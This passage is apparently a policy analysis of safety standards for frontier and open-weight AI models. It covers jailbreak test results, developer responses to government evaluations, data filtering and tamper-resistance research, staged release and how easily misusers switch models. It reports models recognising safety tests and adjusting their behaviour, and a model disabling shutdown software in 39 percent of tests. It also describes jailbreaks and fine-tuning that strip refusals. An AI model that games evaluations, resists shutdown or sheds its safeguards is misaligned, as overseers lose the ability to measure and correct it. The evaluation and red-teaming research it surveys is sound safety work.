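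| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random ones | Among 500 expert ones | Average cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 (xAI) | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | 0 | 0 | None found |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 0 | 0 | None found |

More than three-quarters of the expert jailbreaks were universal on Grok 4.5, and nearly half were on Gemini 3.1 Pro. All four models are closed and come from companies under the same government, so neither nationality nor openness can explain the difference. Investment in filters and monitoring is a better explanation. Timm and colleagues recommend that developers combine several such defences, and say companies have already publicly described and used these methods.

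FAR.AI did not test any Chinese models, so its results can't show whether Grok 4.5 is better or worse guarded than GLM-5.2. They do show that knowing a developer's country is a poor substitute for testing its models. Chinese models also differ from one another. In tests by the Singapore laboratory Neo Research, a three-year-old jailbreak worked on DeepSeek V4 Pro but not on Alibaba's Qwen3.6-Max or Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, according to The Next Web's *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests*.

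Timm and colleagues propose a minimum standard based on their test. A developer meets it if none of the common jailbreaks on their list, alone or in simple combinations, can reliably get practical help with these weapons or with hacking. They say that a pass does not make a model secure, partly because the list leaves out jailbreaks that adapt to the model under attack. A failure is more informative because it means that someone with little money could get past the safeguards and that known methods would have prevented it.

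This makes it a good candidate for a shared pass mark. It only requires developers to use defences their competitors already have, so governments don't have to agree on how much risk is acceptable. But a government that made it a condition of market access and applied it evenly would have had to exclude two of the leading American models in July 2026. An open-weight developer would also have trouble meeting it, because much of the protection Timm and colleagues recommend comes from filters.

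### Whether developers changed anything

If a developer's next model does better, the developer may have been responding to a test, to customers or to its own government, or it may just have trained a better model. Good evidence that the test caused the improvement would be a statement from the developer, or a model that improved on the exact weakness the testers found but not on similar ones. OpenAI and Anthropic come closest to providing this evidence by listing the vulnerabilities UK AISI found in their models. No Chinese developer seems to have said publicly that a foreign government's test led it to change anything.

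Zhipu changed its conduct the most. When it released GLM-5.2 in June 2026, it reported no results for hacking ability, resistance to hijacking, or safeguards, and CAISI noted each omission in its assessment. Four weeks after CAISI published that assessment, Zhipu announced GLM-5.3 with scores on two hacking benchmarks. It also held back the weights for two weeks of safety testing, while giving selected security partners access.

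One of the two benchmarks was ExploitBench, which CAISI and UK AISI had just used. The scores for GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 in Zhipu's comparison match the institutes' figures to the decimal point, so Zhipu may have copied them. By then, two Western governments and a Chinese developer were reporting hacking ability on the same scale without having negotiated an agreement to do so.

Zhipu gave a different reason for the delay, writing in the model's Hugging Face description, *GLM-5.3*, that hacking ability "developed faster than we expected" during training. Zhipu was also working with Concordia AI on a safety framework that provides for staged release, and Washington was considering restrictions on Chinese models at the time. CAISI's report may have contributed to the delay, but these other factors could explain it without the report.

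Zhipu also had commercial reasons to publish the scores it chose. It presents GLM-5.3 as a tool for defenders, and a high score on finding vulnerabilities helps sell it, while publishing how often the model helps attackers would not. A shared capability benchmark can therefore spread quickly among developers while a shared safeguard benchmark does not, even though only the safeguard benchmark puts pressure on developers to strengthen their protections.

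The two-week delay doesn't seem to have made the released model much harder to misuse. GLM-5.2 had refused none of CAISI's exploit tasks, and GLM-5.3 refused none of Irregular's offensive tasks. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) found in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that simple techniques got past its safeguards in 64 to 100 percent of simulated tests, and that the same techniques failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. They work for Anthropic, which competes with Zhipu, but Irregular's result is consistent with theirs. Zhipu had an opportunity to add refusals, because it made GLM-5.3 entirely by retraining GLM-5.2, and developers usually teach a model to refuse at that stage.

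A delay can still help in ways that a test of refusals would not measure. Security partners with early access can find and fix flaws in their software before attackers have the model. Zhipu says its models have found more than 2,400 vulnerabilities, over 1,000 of them critical or high in severity, and it offered to scan open-source projects for their maintainers. Whether two weeks is enough depends on how quickly maintainers issue fixes and users install them.

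Zhipu published a list of vulnerabilities that GLM-5.3 had identified, then removed it and said that future findings would appear in state databases. In *If Chinese AI Goes Rogue, Expect Opacity*, Colville connects this change to Chinese rules on disclosing vulnerabilities and concludes that even a laboratory willing to publish needs the government's permission. Zhipu might therefore not be free to disclose more if a foreign institute asked.

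DeepSeek was slower to deal with a known weakness. CAISI reported that a common jailbreak worked on DeepSeek's most secure model. Seven months later DeepSeek released V4 Pro, and a three-year-old jailbreak worked on it when Neo Research tested it. The two organisations may have used different jailbreaks, but if DeepSeek had acted on CAISI's finding, it would probably have tested V4 Pro against old, well-known ones.

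Fangcun ran 34 evaluations of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and found it safer than earlier V4 models in situations involving blackmail, access to dangerous tools and instructions to allow a shutdown. When warned that shutdown was imminent, it still disabled the shutdown software in 39 percent of tests, but in only 2 percent when the testers explicitly told it to allow the shutdown. The Straits Times' *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* also reports that DeepSeek gave Fangcun no funding or special access. These tests mostly measure whether the model stays under its user's control, so they do not show whether DeepSeek has made it less helpful to a user who means harm.

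Fangcun's work also matters because Chinese developers can't easily dismiss it as politics, as they may a critical report from Washington. The company's core members come from Tsinghua University in Beijing. Its chief executive told Chinese state media that the aim was to highlight problems common to the whole industry (Global Times, *Chinese AI firm Fangcun urges greater attention to AI safety*). If DeepSeek's next model improves on the shutdown tests in particular, that will be some evidence that domestic testers have influence.

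Four days before Moonshot planned to publish Kimi K3's weights, UK AISI and CAISI reported that the model's safeguards allowed exploit development. Moonshot still published the weights. In the same report, the agencies rated K3 well behind American models on hacking, which may have reassured the company. Four days was also too short for much retraining, but Moonshot could have delayed publication, as Zhipu did a month later.

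Progress at American companies can be just as uneven. Experts working with FAR.AI found ten universal jailbreaks for biology on xAI's Grok 4.3 and none on Grok 4.5. In the other four areas, Grok 4.5 had about as many as Grok 4.3 or more. Only biology improved, which suggests that xAI worked on that area deliberately. FAR.AI published its comparison after both models were out, so the publication can't have prompted the work.

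Chinese developers seldom publish enough for outsiders to follow such changes. The research firm SemiAnalysis reviewed 857 models that nine leading Chinese companies released between 2021 and September 15, 2026. It found published safety results for 31 of them, or 3.6 percent, and only nine of those had results at or before launch. The Indian Express' *China AI developers publish safety tests for just 3.6% of model releases* notes that the companies could have tested models privately and that SemiAnalysis gave no comparable figure for American developers. The count also treats minor variants and flagship models equally. Still, no major Chinese developer had published results covering hacking, biology and loss of control together for a leading text model.

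### What hosts check before they offer a model

Companies that host models could act on test results even when developers do not. Remler could find only one major American provider that had ever publicly claimed to test a specific Chinese model: Microsoft, when it announced that it would host DeepSeek-R1. Amazon and Google had made no such claim.

Microsoft has since stepped back from its claim. Its documentation now says that models it does not sell directly, including open-weight Chinese models, "have not been evaluated by Microsoft", and it leaves customers to assess risk and safety themselves, as Just Security reports. Hosts may run tests they do not disclose, but a Chinese model's presence in Microsoft's catalogue does not necessarily mean that Microsoft has approved it.

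Leaving the assessment to customers makes some sense for ordinary business risks. A bank knows better than Microsoft how much a wrong answer would harm it, and it can test the model on its own work. But this approach makes little sense for misuse, because a customer who rents a model to write attack code will not report that its refusals are too weak.

By the end of September 2026, CAISI had described GLM-5.3 as the most capable open-weight model for hacking, and Anthropic had published its results on the model's safeguards. Amazon's cloud service still began offering the model in October, according to Zhipu. Amazon may have added its own filters, which would be a reasonable response to the findings. The public tests don't show whether it did, because CAISI and Irregular ran the weights themselves and did not test the model as Amazon provides it.

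To find out whether hosts protect against misuse, a government would have to test each host's version of a model separately. It could send the same requests to the model's weights run without filters, to the developer's service and to the main cloud providers. The differences would show how much protection each operator's filters add, and hosts that add none would have a reason to change before customers saw the results. This would cost less than testing new models from scratch, since the model and the questions would be the same for every host.

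### When models recognise a test

All these results depend on models behaving the same way for a tester as for anyone else. Neo Research examined this with a version of an Anthropic test that places a model in a fictional scenario where its goals or continued operation are under threat. It counted how often each model recognised the test and adjusted its response. Kimi K2.6 did so 60 percent of the time, GLM-5.1 39 percent and DeepSeek V4 Pro 17 percent. An American model, Claude 4.5 Opus, had the highest rate, at nearly 80 percent.

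The researchers attribute V4 Pro's low score to weaker reasoning rather than to honesty. Its written reasoning identified the scenario as probably fictional, but its actions did not consistently reflect this. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that Chinese models had scored close to zero only a few months earlier. More capable models generally recognise tests more often, so the problem will probably get worse.

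Recognition can undermine a pass mark. Suppose a model behaves harmfully in a share *a* of cases when it recognises a test and in a larger share *b* when it does not. If it recognises a share *r* of the tests, the tester will measure

ra + (1 − r)b

The recognition rates in the next table come from Neo Research, and all the other figures are invented. In this example, every model behaves harmfully in 1 percent of cases when it recognises a test and in 10 percent when it doesn't, and the pass mark is 5 percent.

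| Recognition rate | Measured harmful behaviour | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 17% (DeepSeek V4 Pro) | 8.5% | Fails |
| 39% (GLM-5.1) | 6.5% | Fails |
| 60% (Kimi K2.6) | 4.6% | Passes |
| 80% (Claude 4.5 Opus) | 2.8% | Passes |

All four models in this example would do harm at twice the permitted rate in ordinary use, but the two that are better at detecting tests would pass. A developer could therefore pass by training a model that detects tests better, even if nobody at the company intended to cheat. Fangcun raised a similar concern about DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, saying that the model often seemed to detect that it was being evaluated, so its results might not fully reflect normal use.

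Whether a model recognizes that it is being tested probably matters less for simple tests of misuse. A tester and an attacker can send the same question about a pathogen, and a model that refuses one will usually refuse the other. Recognition matters more for long tasks in artificial surroundings, such as a simulated company network, where it can distort results in either direction. A model might hide what it can do, which would make it look less dangerous. It might also treat the network as an exercise and help with an attack that it would refuse to carry out on a real company. That could explain some of the missing refusals in the tests of Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3, although GTG-1002's operators also got help from Claude by claiming that their attack was a defensive test.

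Testers can look for signs in a model's written reasoning that it recognized the test, as Neo Research did with V4 Pro. Open weights make this easier because the tester can see all the reasoning and examine the model's internal workings, while the developer of a closed model may show only a summary of the reasoning. A shared standard could require testers to publish the recognition rate beside the score, and to repeat the test in a more realistic setting whenever that rate is high enough to change the result.

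## Whether safeguards last once a model's weights are public

CAISI and UK AISI tested Chinese models without altering the weights. Someone who downloads a model can alter its weights before using it, so a good result on such tests is reassuring only if the model's safeguards still work after such changes.

### Why filters disappear and refusals can be removed

The filters that an operator runs around a model are separate from its weights, so people who download the weights do not get the filters. Some developers also publish filters, as Meta has done for its Llama models, but a person running a model privately can leave them off.

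Refusals come with the weights, but they are fragile. Developers usually teach a model to refuse late in training, after it has learned most of what it knows. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) quotes earlier research which found that late training rarely changes a model's underlying abilities and instead adds a thin "wrapper" around them. More training can remove the wrapper and leave the abilities intact. Özcan and colleagues warn that users can also weaken a model's safeguards by accident while adapting it to their own work, and that standard evaluations often miss the change.

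Because its testers changed only the prompts, CAISI called its results for GLM-5.2 a "lower bound" on how easily people could misuse the model.

*TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) tested how much nine kinds of modification could weaken the safeguards of 21 open-weight models, most of them small, using many settings for each kind. An attempt counted only if the model kept at least 90 percent of its score on a test of general knowledge, because a model that has lost most of its knowledge is little use to an attacker. An automated grader then scored the model's answers to harmful requests from 0 (a refusal or useless answer) to 1 (a specific and convincing one). For every model, at least one modification raised the score above 0.74. In a smaller trial, models with 32 billion and 70 billion parameters were about as easy to modify as the small ones.

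Other researchers had trained five of the 21 to resist tampering, but the training made little difference to most of them. One defence lowered the worst score by 0.12, but even before any tampering it had cut the model's score on the general-knowledge test from about 45 percent to 18 percent, a loss few developers would accept.

### Leaving dangerous biology out of the training data

All these defences try to stop a model from using knowledge it already has. A developer can instead keep the knowledge out by removing hazardous text from the training data. The most detailed public test of this idea for biology is *Deep Ignorance*, by researchers at the non-profit EleutherAI, UK AISI and the University of Oxford.

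O'Brien and colleagues trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters, on 550 billion tokens of text. To find the hazardous text, they had an AI model list terms from about 24,000 scientific papers on dual-use biology. A simple program then flagged every document that contained at least two of the terms. The strictest filter removed all flagged documents, about 8 percent of those in the main phase of training. In a milder version, a small AI classifier checked the documents flagged for the final phase and kept roughly half of them. The classifier needed less than 1 percent of the computing power used for training.

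The researchers used WMDP, the set of multiple-choice biology questions, to measure what the models had learned. They found that a model could score 46 percent just by choosing the longest answer, so they dropped the questions whose answers other models could guess without reading the question. They also ran a version in which the model never saw the options side by side, and the filtered models did no better than chance on it. The filtered models' scores on tests of general knowledge, reading and common sense did not fall noticeably, although O'Brien and colleagues caution that removing so much text could have effects these tests miss.

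The researchers then tried to restore the missing knowledge by training the filtered models for 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens of the kind of biology text they had removed. The models still knew much less than an unfiltered one. Earlier defences, which developers add after the main training, usually fail within a few hundred steps. Retraining on unrelated text did not restore the knowledge either, so a company that adapted a filtered model for its own business would be unlikely to bring it back by accident.

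The filter failed when the missing information was in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers, and the filtered models answered them well when given the relevant abstract. Circuit breaking, which disrupts the model's processing of hazardous material, prevented this. But no combination of defences worked when the researchers both retrained the model and supplied the abstract.

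O'Brien and colleagues point out that a model adds little when a person can find the right paper, because that person could read it without the model's help. This argument is persuasive for a small model that copies an answer from an abstract, but less so for a strong model that can search for papers, work out which ones matter and explain them to a novice.

They also tested training the model on false information about dangerous topics, which the Frontier Model Forum lists as an experimental safeguard. This did not clearly improve on filtering alone, and it often raised the filtered models' scores. The researchers suspect the false documents still taught the models enough about biology to guess better.

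Ten thousand steps is a good result compared with other defences, but O'Brien and colleagues concede that it is not much training in absolute terms. Someone able to run 100 steps could probably run many more for little extra money. The researchers think good training data would be a bigger obstacle. WMDP and its accompanying papers cost more than $200,000 to produce, and they are a fairly harmless stand-in for what an attacker would need.

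### How hard the missing knowledge is to restore

Researchers have since looked for more precise filters. Filtering whole documents discards harmless text along with hazardous passages, and it can miss a hazardous sentence in a document that looks harmless. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) tested removing individual words and phrases. The study used medicine as a harmless substitute for dangerous biology because its models, with up to 1.8 billion parameters, were too small to show dangerous abilities.

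The largest filtered model was as poor at predicting medical text as an unfiltered model trained with about one seven-thousandth of the computing power. Removing whole documents was less effective, equivalent to cutting computing power by a factor of about 30. The largest model scored near chance on two sets of medical exam questions, lost a little ability in biology and lost none that the researchers could detect in other subjects. It also learned to refuse medical questions more reliably than an unfiltered model, so a developer can combine filtering with refusals.

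Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, went further and trained a model to be bad at medicine. They removed medical documents from the training data, then used some of them at regular intervals to train the model not to predict such text. The next table shows how much medical text their largest model, with about a billion parameters, needed to match an unfiltered one.

| Method | Tokens of medical text needed to undo it |
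|---|---|
| Removing medical documents | 0.10 million |
| Removing documents, then unlearning after training | 0.15 million |
| Removing medical words and phrases | 0.23 million |
| Removing documents and suppressing medicine during training | 2.09 million |

Suppression was about 20 times as hard to undo as removing documents alone, and its advantage grew with model size. Yet 2 million tokens, which would fit in a shelf of novels, is only about a ten-thousandth of the text the model was trained on.

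This is far fewer than the 300 million tokens in *Deep Ignorance*, but the two figures measure different things. Glarou and Jaggi measured how soon a filtered model could predict medical text as well as an unfiltered one, while O'Brien and colleagues tested whether their model could answer questions. A model can probably pick up the vocabulary and style of medical writing long before it learns many facts. A small unfiltered model also knows little medicine, so a filtered one has less to catch up on. Two developers who reported their models' resistance in tokens could therefore mislead buyers unless they used the same test.

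All these methods depend on recognising hazardous text, and some of that text will be missed. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) describes a way to reduce the damage, in which the developer steers unwanted knowledge into a chosen part of the model during training and then erases that part. In experiments on small models, this removed the knowledge better than filtering did when some of the training text was mislabelled.

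Rathi and Radford warn that filtering's success with small models may not extend to very capable ones, which might learn a dangerous skill from the few examples a filter misses. Nobody has published a comparable experiment on a model near the size of Kimi K3.

### Why filtering is weaker in models of DNA and proteins

The evidence is less encouraging for biological foundation models, which learn from DNA or protein sequences instead of ordinary text. Scientists use them for tasks such as predicting how a mutation will affect a protein, but somebody could misuse them to make a virus more dangerous. The developers of Evo 2 left the genomes of viruses that infect humans and other complex organisms out of its training data.

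*Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (Wei, Che and colleagues, November 2025) introduced BioRiskEval, a set of tests for whether such filtering works. The tests measure how well a model predicts the sequences of viruses, the effects of mutations and the severity of an infection. When the researchers retrained a version of Evo 2 on viruses related to those missing from its training data, it quickly improved on the missing viruses too. Even without retraining, they found signals inside the model that predicted some of the dangerous traits about as well as signals in models trained on unfiltered data.

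A likely reason for the difference is that related viruses share many patterns, so a model can infer much about one family from another. A fact about a laboratory technique is harder to infer if every document that mentions it has been removed from the training data. Filtering may therefore work better for chatbots than for genome models, even when developers remove the same topic from both.

The recovered abilities were weak, however. Scale, an AI company whose researchers took part, reports that the model's predictions about mutations had a correlation of only about 0.2 with the real effects, where 1 would be perfect, and considers this far too low for reliable misuse. BioRiskEval is therefore evidence that filtering fails to keep the knowledge out, but it does not show that Evo 2 is already a useful weapon.

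If attackers need data to undo a filter, governments could restrict the data. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) proposes five levels of control. The great majority of biological data would stay open. The highest level would cover data on changes that make potential pandemic viruses more dangerous. Approved researchers would analyse this data on secure computers without taking copies away. The controls would apply to newly created data, and governments would lift them for a pathogen causing a major outbreak.

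Bloomfield and colleagues argue that such controls would make it safer to publish models openly. But the plan can't recall data that is already public, and databases in different countries would need to follow much the same rules. It also assumes a model needs laboratory measurements of what viruses do. Bloomfield and colleagues acknowledge that some models already predict a good deal from genetic sequences alone, and that they would need to revise their levels if this became common.

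### Why filtering suits biology better than hacking

*Deep Ignorance* hypothesizes that filtering training data works for precise scientific knowledge because that knowledge comes from a small share of documents, which a developer can remove. Filtering has done little to prevent tendencies such as rudeness or a willingness to help with harmful requests, which don't depend on particular facts.

Hacking seems to fall between the two. A model needs some specialised knowledge to attack a network, but much of the work is ordinary programming, persistence and good use of tools. When OpenAI tried to make its open-weight model gpt-oss better at hacking, most of the model's failures came from general weaknesses, such as misjudging how long a command would take or giving up too early on a promising approach. Searching the web rarely helped. Even if a developer removed every hacking manual from the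 training data, a model might still get better at hacking as its programming improved.

A model can also practise hacking more easily than biology. When it attacks a test computer, it gets immediate feedback on whether the attack worked, and Zhipu more than doubled GLM-5.2's score on exploit development through further training of this sort. A model can't run a virus experiment on its own and learn from the result. Removing knowledge of software flaws would also hurt defenders, who need that knowledge to fix them. In biology, removal would affect a smaller group, mainly virologists and vaccine developers, who may have to use a different model.

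Even in biology, partial filtering of training data may achieve little. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) reports that OpenAI removed some hazardous material from gpt-oss's training data and roughly halved several biological datasets. The researchers compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, which had similar general ability but was trained without this reduction. After they trained both models not to refuse, gpt-oss did about as well on biology as its general ability would suggest.

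A standard that only required developers to say whether they filter their data would be too easy to satisfy. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes safety filters that removed personal data and sexual content, and leaves filters for "individual harms" to future models. A developer with only these filters could truthfully claim to filter for safety without removing any biology data. Testers would have to measure the finished model's knowledge, before and after a little more training.

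### Testing a model after someone has modified it

OpenAI's study of gpt-oss is the best public example of such a test. Before publishing the weights in August 2025, OpenAI modified copies of the larger model, which has about 120 billion parameters, to try to make them as dangerous as possible. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) lists two questions the study was meant to answer. The first was whether an attacker could raise the model to "High" capability in biology and chemistry or in hacking. For biology, OpenAI defines "High" as giving novices meaningful help to create known threats. The second was whether releasing the model would significantly advance what open models could do in biology.

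Wallace and colleagues imagined an attacker with strong technical skills and a computing budget of more than a million dollars, but unable to train a comparable model from scratch. They first trained the model to stop refusing, which brought its refusals close to zero without reducing its other abilities. They then trained it further in biology, including practice at searching the web, and separately in hacking.

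On a set of long written questions about biological threats, the published model scored zero because it refused to answer, while the modified model scored higher than the experts. Testing only the published version would not have revealed what the model knew. However, even the modified model did worse than experts at finding errors in laboratory protocols.

The modified model beat OpenAI's closed model o3 by a single point on one of four internal biology tests and did worse on the other three. OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below High. The extra training improved hacking ability little, and the model could not complete any of the simulated network attacks without hints. OpenAI's safety advisory group concluded that gpt-oss did not reach High in either area.

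For the second question, Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking. On most of the biology tests, at least one of these open models already scored close to or above the published gpt-oss. The modified gpt-oss generally scored a little higher than all of them. But OpenAI had not modified the other models in the same way, so the comparison probably overstated gpt-oss's lead. That makes OpenAI's conclusion that the release added little risk more believable.

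The study still has weaknesses as a template for a standard. OpenAI chose the tests, modified the model and decided whether to publish, though SecureBio ran some tests with it. Wallace and colleagues also list reasons they could have missed some of the model's potential. They used fairly simple tools and did not try putting back the documents that the filter had removed. An attacker can also wait for better methods than those available when the model was tested before release.

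Independent testers are especially important for tamper-resistant defences. Hossain and colleagues cite a review which found that researchers who propose these defences often claim they withstand thousands or tens of thousands of training steps. When other teams attacked the best of these defences, the defences held for only several hundred steps. TamperBench could supply part of a shared test, since anyone can run the same modifications on different models. But it mainly measures whether refusals survive, so testers would also need to measure how much real help the modified model gives.

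A shared standard would have to specify the assumed attacker's budget and skill, because any open-weight model fails against someone with unlimited resources. It would also need rules for handling the modified models, because a successful test produces the dangerous model that the test is supposed to prevent, and that model could be stolen. OpenAI did not publish its modified versions. A small developer may lack both the money for such tests and the security to run them safely, which is a good reason to let a government institute run them before release.

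### What a comparison with existing models permits

OpenAI's second question is appealing because withholding a new model protects few people if an equally capable one is already free to download. But each new model raises the baseline, which makes the next comparison more permissive.

Suppose that the best open model scores *b* on a test of dangerous biology, and a standard lets developers publish anything that scores at most *d* points higher. After *k* releases, the best open model can score as much as

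b + kd

If the best score *b* is 50 and each release can raise it by *d* = 3, ten releases can take it to 80. If novices can make a weapon with help from a model that scores 80, the last developer will have published such a model even though every developer followed the rule. Wallace and colleagues therefore advise developers to consider a model's absolute risk as well, so that a series of small increases does not bring open models to a High or critical level.

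A ceiling on absolute capability would prevent the drift if it applied regardless of what other developers had published. OpenAI effectively used such a ceiling when it asked whether gpt-oss could reach High. A ceiling matters more now than it did then because open models may have passed the level at which OpenAI became cautious. In July 2025, as a precaution, OpenAI began treating one of its closed products as High in biology. CAISI rates GLM-5.2's overall ability as similar to that of an OpenAI model released in December 2025, but it has not measured how much biological uplift GLM-5.2 gives.

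### Releasing a model in stages

A developer whose model fails a worst-case test can still offer limited access to it. Özcan and colleagues argue for tiered release, in which evidence about a model's safety determines how much access people get. The framework that Zhipu was preparing with Concordia AI follows the same idea. Forms of access differ in what protects against misuse and how that protection can fail.

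| Form of release | Remaining protection | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Service run by the developer | Refusals, filters and monitoring | A jailbreak gets past them |
| Full weights for vetted users | Identity checks and contracts | One user leaks a copy |
| Filtered weights for everyone | Gaps in the model's knowledge | A user retrains the model or supplies the information |
| Full weights for everyone | Refusals | A user removes them |

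A developer can move a model to a more open tier at any time but cannot move it back. It therefore makes sense to offer the model as a service first, run the worst-case tests while outside researchers look for problems, and publish the weights only if the results are good. The delay also gives defenders time to prepare, as Zhipu's partners had with GLM-5.3.

Rathi and Radford suggest offering two versions of the same model. The public would get one trained on filtered data, and trusted users, such as vaccine researchers, would get one with the full range of knowledge. Most of the effect of filtering comes early in training, so the developer could add the missing material back fairly cheaply instead of training the second version from scratch, although Rathi and Radford think this would still be expensive for an attacker. O'Brien and colleagues propose something similar for closed models,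 in which only trusted users could connect the model to a database of dual-use knowledge.

The tier in which vetted users hold the full weights is the weak point. If a developer gives copies to 50 laboratories, and each has a 1 percent chance of leaking its copy in a year, the chance of at least one leak is about 39 percent (1 − 0.99⁵⁰). Letting the laboratories use the model on the developer's machines would avoid most of this risk. But the scientists would lose some freedom to modify the model, and a hospital or foreign government might not want to send its data to the developer.

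Tiers also need a shared definition. Otherwise companies might all sort their models into green, yellow and red tiers and still disagree about which models belong in each.

### What hardware still prevents

After a developer publishes full weights, the size of the model is still an obstacle. The memory needed to hold the weights, in bytes, is

M = N × b / 8

Here N is the number of parameters and b is the number of bits used to store each one. The table shows the results for Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters, and for a model with 70 billion.

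| Bits per parameter | Kimi K3 | 80-gigabyte chips needed | 70-billion-parameter model | 80-gigabyte chips needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 5.6 terabytes | 70 | 140 gigabytes | 2 |
| 8 | 2.8 terabytes | 35 | 70 gigabytes | 1 |
| 4 | 1.4 terabytes | 18 | 35 gigabytes | 1 |
| 2 | 0.7 terabytes | 9 | 18 gigabytes | 1 |

These are minimum figures, since the chips also need working memory.

Compression lets people run a model on less hardware, with some loss of accuracy. The loss can be small. CAISI tested GLM-5.2 at 8 bits per weight instead of 16, after checking that the compressed version did about as well on two benchmarks as Zhipu had reported. CAISI believes that Zhipu's own service uses the same compression. Compressing to 2 bits usually reduces accuracy more. Users can also keep most of the weights in ordinary memory or on a disk, which is much cheaper than using AI chips but makes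 the model very slow.

Smaller models weaken the barrier further. Developers often release several sizes at once, and train the small ones on the large one's answers. When DeepSeek published R1 in January 2025, it also published six smaller models trained this way, some of which could run on a laptop. Özcan and colleagues found that among the ten most downloaded text models on Hugging Face, the largest was about 400 times the size of the smallest. Small models can store fewer rare facts, which may limit their help with biology more than with programming. But they keep improving, and Wallace and colleagues think even small open models could reach High if progress continues at a similar pace.

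Hardware requirements are also a poor defence against tampering, because only one person has to remove the safeguards. Modifying a very large model may take a lot of computing power and skill, but whoever succeeds can publish a version that no longer refuses harmful requests, and anyone can download it. People have done this with many open models. A worst-case test should therefore assume a skilled modifier, even if most people who would misuse the model are novices.

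### Hosts, repositories and licences

Most people who want to use a model as large as Kimi K3 will need to either pay a company to run it for them or rent machines and run it themselves. A company that sells a model's answers sees every question and can filter it, but a company that rents out bare machines usually doesn't look at what its customers run on them. A rule that covered only the sale of answers would miss an attacker who rented machines. Businesses and hospitals would have serious objections to a rule that made cloud companies inspect their customers' private work. Checking the identity of customers who rent large numbers of advanced chips would be less intrusive, but it would not catch someone running a small model on a single chip.

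Repositories could refuse to carry the most dangerous models or versions with their safeguards removed. Hugging Face is an attractive place to start because so many people use it, but it hosted more than 200,000 text-generation models in July 2025, according to Özcan and colleagues, too many to run a worst-case test on each. It could concentrate on the few very capable models and modified versions of them. Removing a file makes it harder for casual users to find, but anyone with a copy can still share it directly or upload it elsewhere, such as to ModelScope, a Chinese repository run by Alibaba.

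Licences work best on companies that have customers and assets to lose. A developer could require any business that hosts its model to run a biological filter and block users who repeatedly trigger it, and could sue a business that didn't comply. A licence does much less against someone with a private copy. Özcan and colleagues cite allegations that Chinese military researchers used Meta's open-weight models although Meta's licence prohibited military use.

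These controls are therefore strongest for a very large model in the months after its release, when most users depend on a few hosts and no small model is as good yet. Governments can use that time to get hosts to add filters, but they can't count on it lasting, because the developer may publish a smaller version the same day.

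## Whether partial adoption helps when a user can switch models

A company that hosts a foreign model can block harmful requests, but a user it refuses may get the same help from another company or by downloading a model. No standard proposed so far covers every capable model. How much a partial standard reduces misuse therefore depends on what users do after a refusal.

### The arithmetic of switching

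Suppose that 100 people would each misuse a model once. Let c be the share who use a model that follows the standard, e the share of those whom its safeguards stop, and s the share of those stopped who then succeed with another model. The number of misuses prevented is

100 × c × e × (1 − s)

The values below are illustrative, because nobody seems to have measured these shares among real misusers. If c = 0.8 and e = 0.9, the safeguards initially stop 72 of 100 people. If 90 percent of those 72 succeed with another model, the standard prevents 7.2 misuses. If only 20 percent do, the same standard and safeguards prevent 57.6, eight times as many.

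Wider adoption prevents little additional misuse while users can still switch models easily. With switching (s) at 0.9, raising adoption (c) from 0.8 to 0.95 increases the number of misuse cases prevented only from 7.2 to about 8.6. But each developer that joins also leaves users with one fewer alternative, which should lower s.

How far s falls depends on how persistent people are. If nine of ten equally capable models have perfect safeguards and the tenth has none, someone who picks one at random and gives up after a refusal has a 90 percent chance of failing. The chance falls to 70 percent for someone who tries three models, and someone who tries all ten always succeeds. A single capable model outside the standard is therefore enough for the most determined people, but it makes little difference to those who give up quickly.

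No one can infer c from market share either. The OpenRouter rankings that Hall cites count everyone's use, but people who plan to do harm have a reason to start with a poorly guarded model.

### What makes switching easy or hard

The value of s depends on the task. Almost any recent model can write a convincing phishing email, so if one model refuses, the user loses little by switching to another. The loss can be larger for browser attacks. When UK AISI and CAISI ran ExploitBench in July 2026, Kimi K3 never achieved the most severe kind of attack, while the best American models often did. A user blocked by those models' safeguards probably would not have got the same help from K3. A few weeks later, Zhipu's GLM-5.3 scored much higher than K3 on the same benchmark, so an estimate of s for hacking can go out of date quickly.

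Cost usually makes switching easier. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compares prices on hacking tasks that both models in a pair solved every time. Claude Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task, compared with $6.12 for GLM-5.2. Claude Opus 4.5 cost $12.50, compared with $0.28 for DeepSeek V4 Pro. These figures use the developers' advertised prices for their own services. But someone who wants to avoid a host's filters and monitoring altogether may have to rent or buy expensive hardware.

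Switching can also take skill, although less than it used to. Hanna Foerster, a computer scientist at Cambridge quoted by Hall, says much of the danger lies in the software around a model, which lets it run code and use files. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reports that free attack programs such as PentAGI now reproduce much of the software behind the GTG-1002 campaign. A group that has such a program can probably connect a different model to it with little work.

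Finally, a misuser has to know which model to try. Timm and colleagues warn that people could "shop around", since the cost of defeating safeguards varied more than a hundredfold among the American models they tested. Published comparisons put pressure on the worst developers, but they also show misusers which models have the weakest safeguards. Testers can limit this problem by telling a developer about a weakness before publishing the score.

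### How long open models take to catch up

Switching gets easier as open models improve. If open models match a closed model after some months, a standard that only closed developers follow can keep the new ability from misusers for about that long. The delay exists because open developers are behind, and the standard stops people from avoiding it by misusing the closed model.

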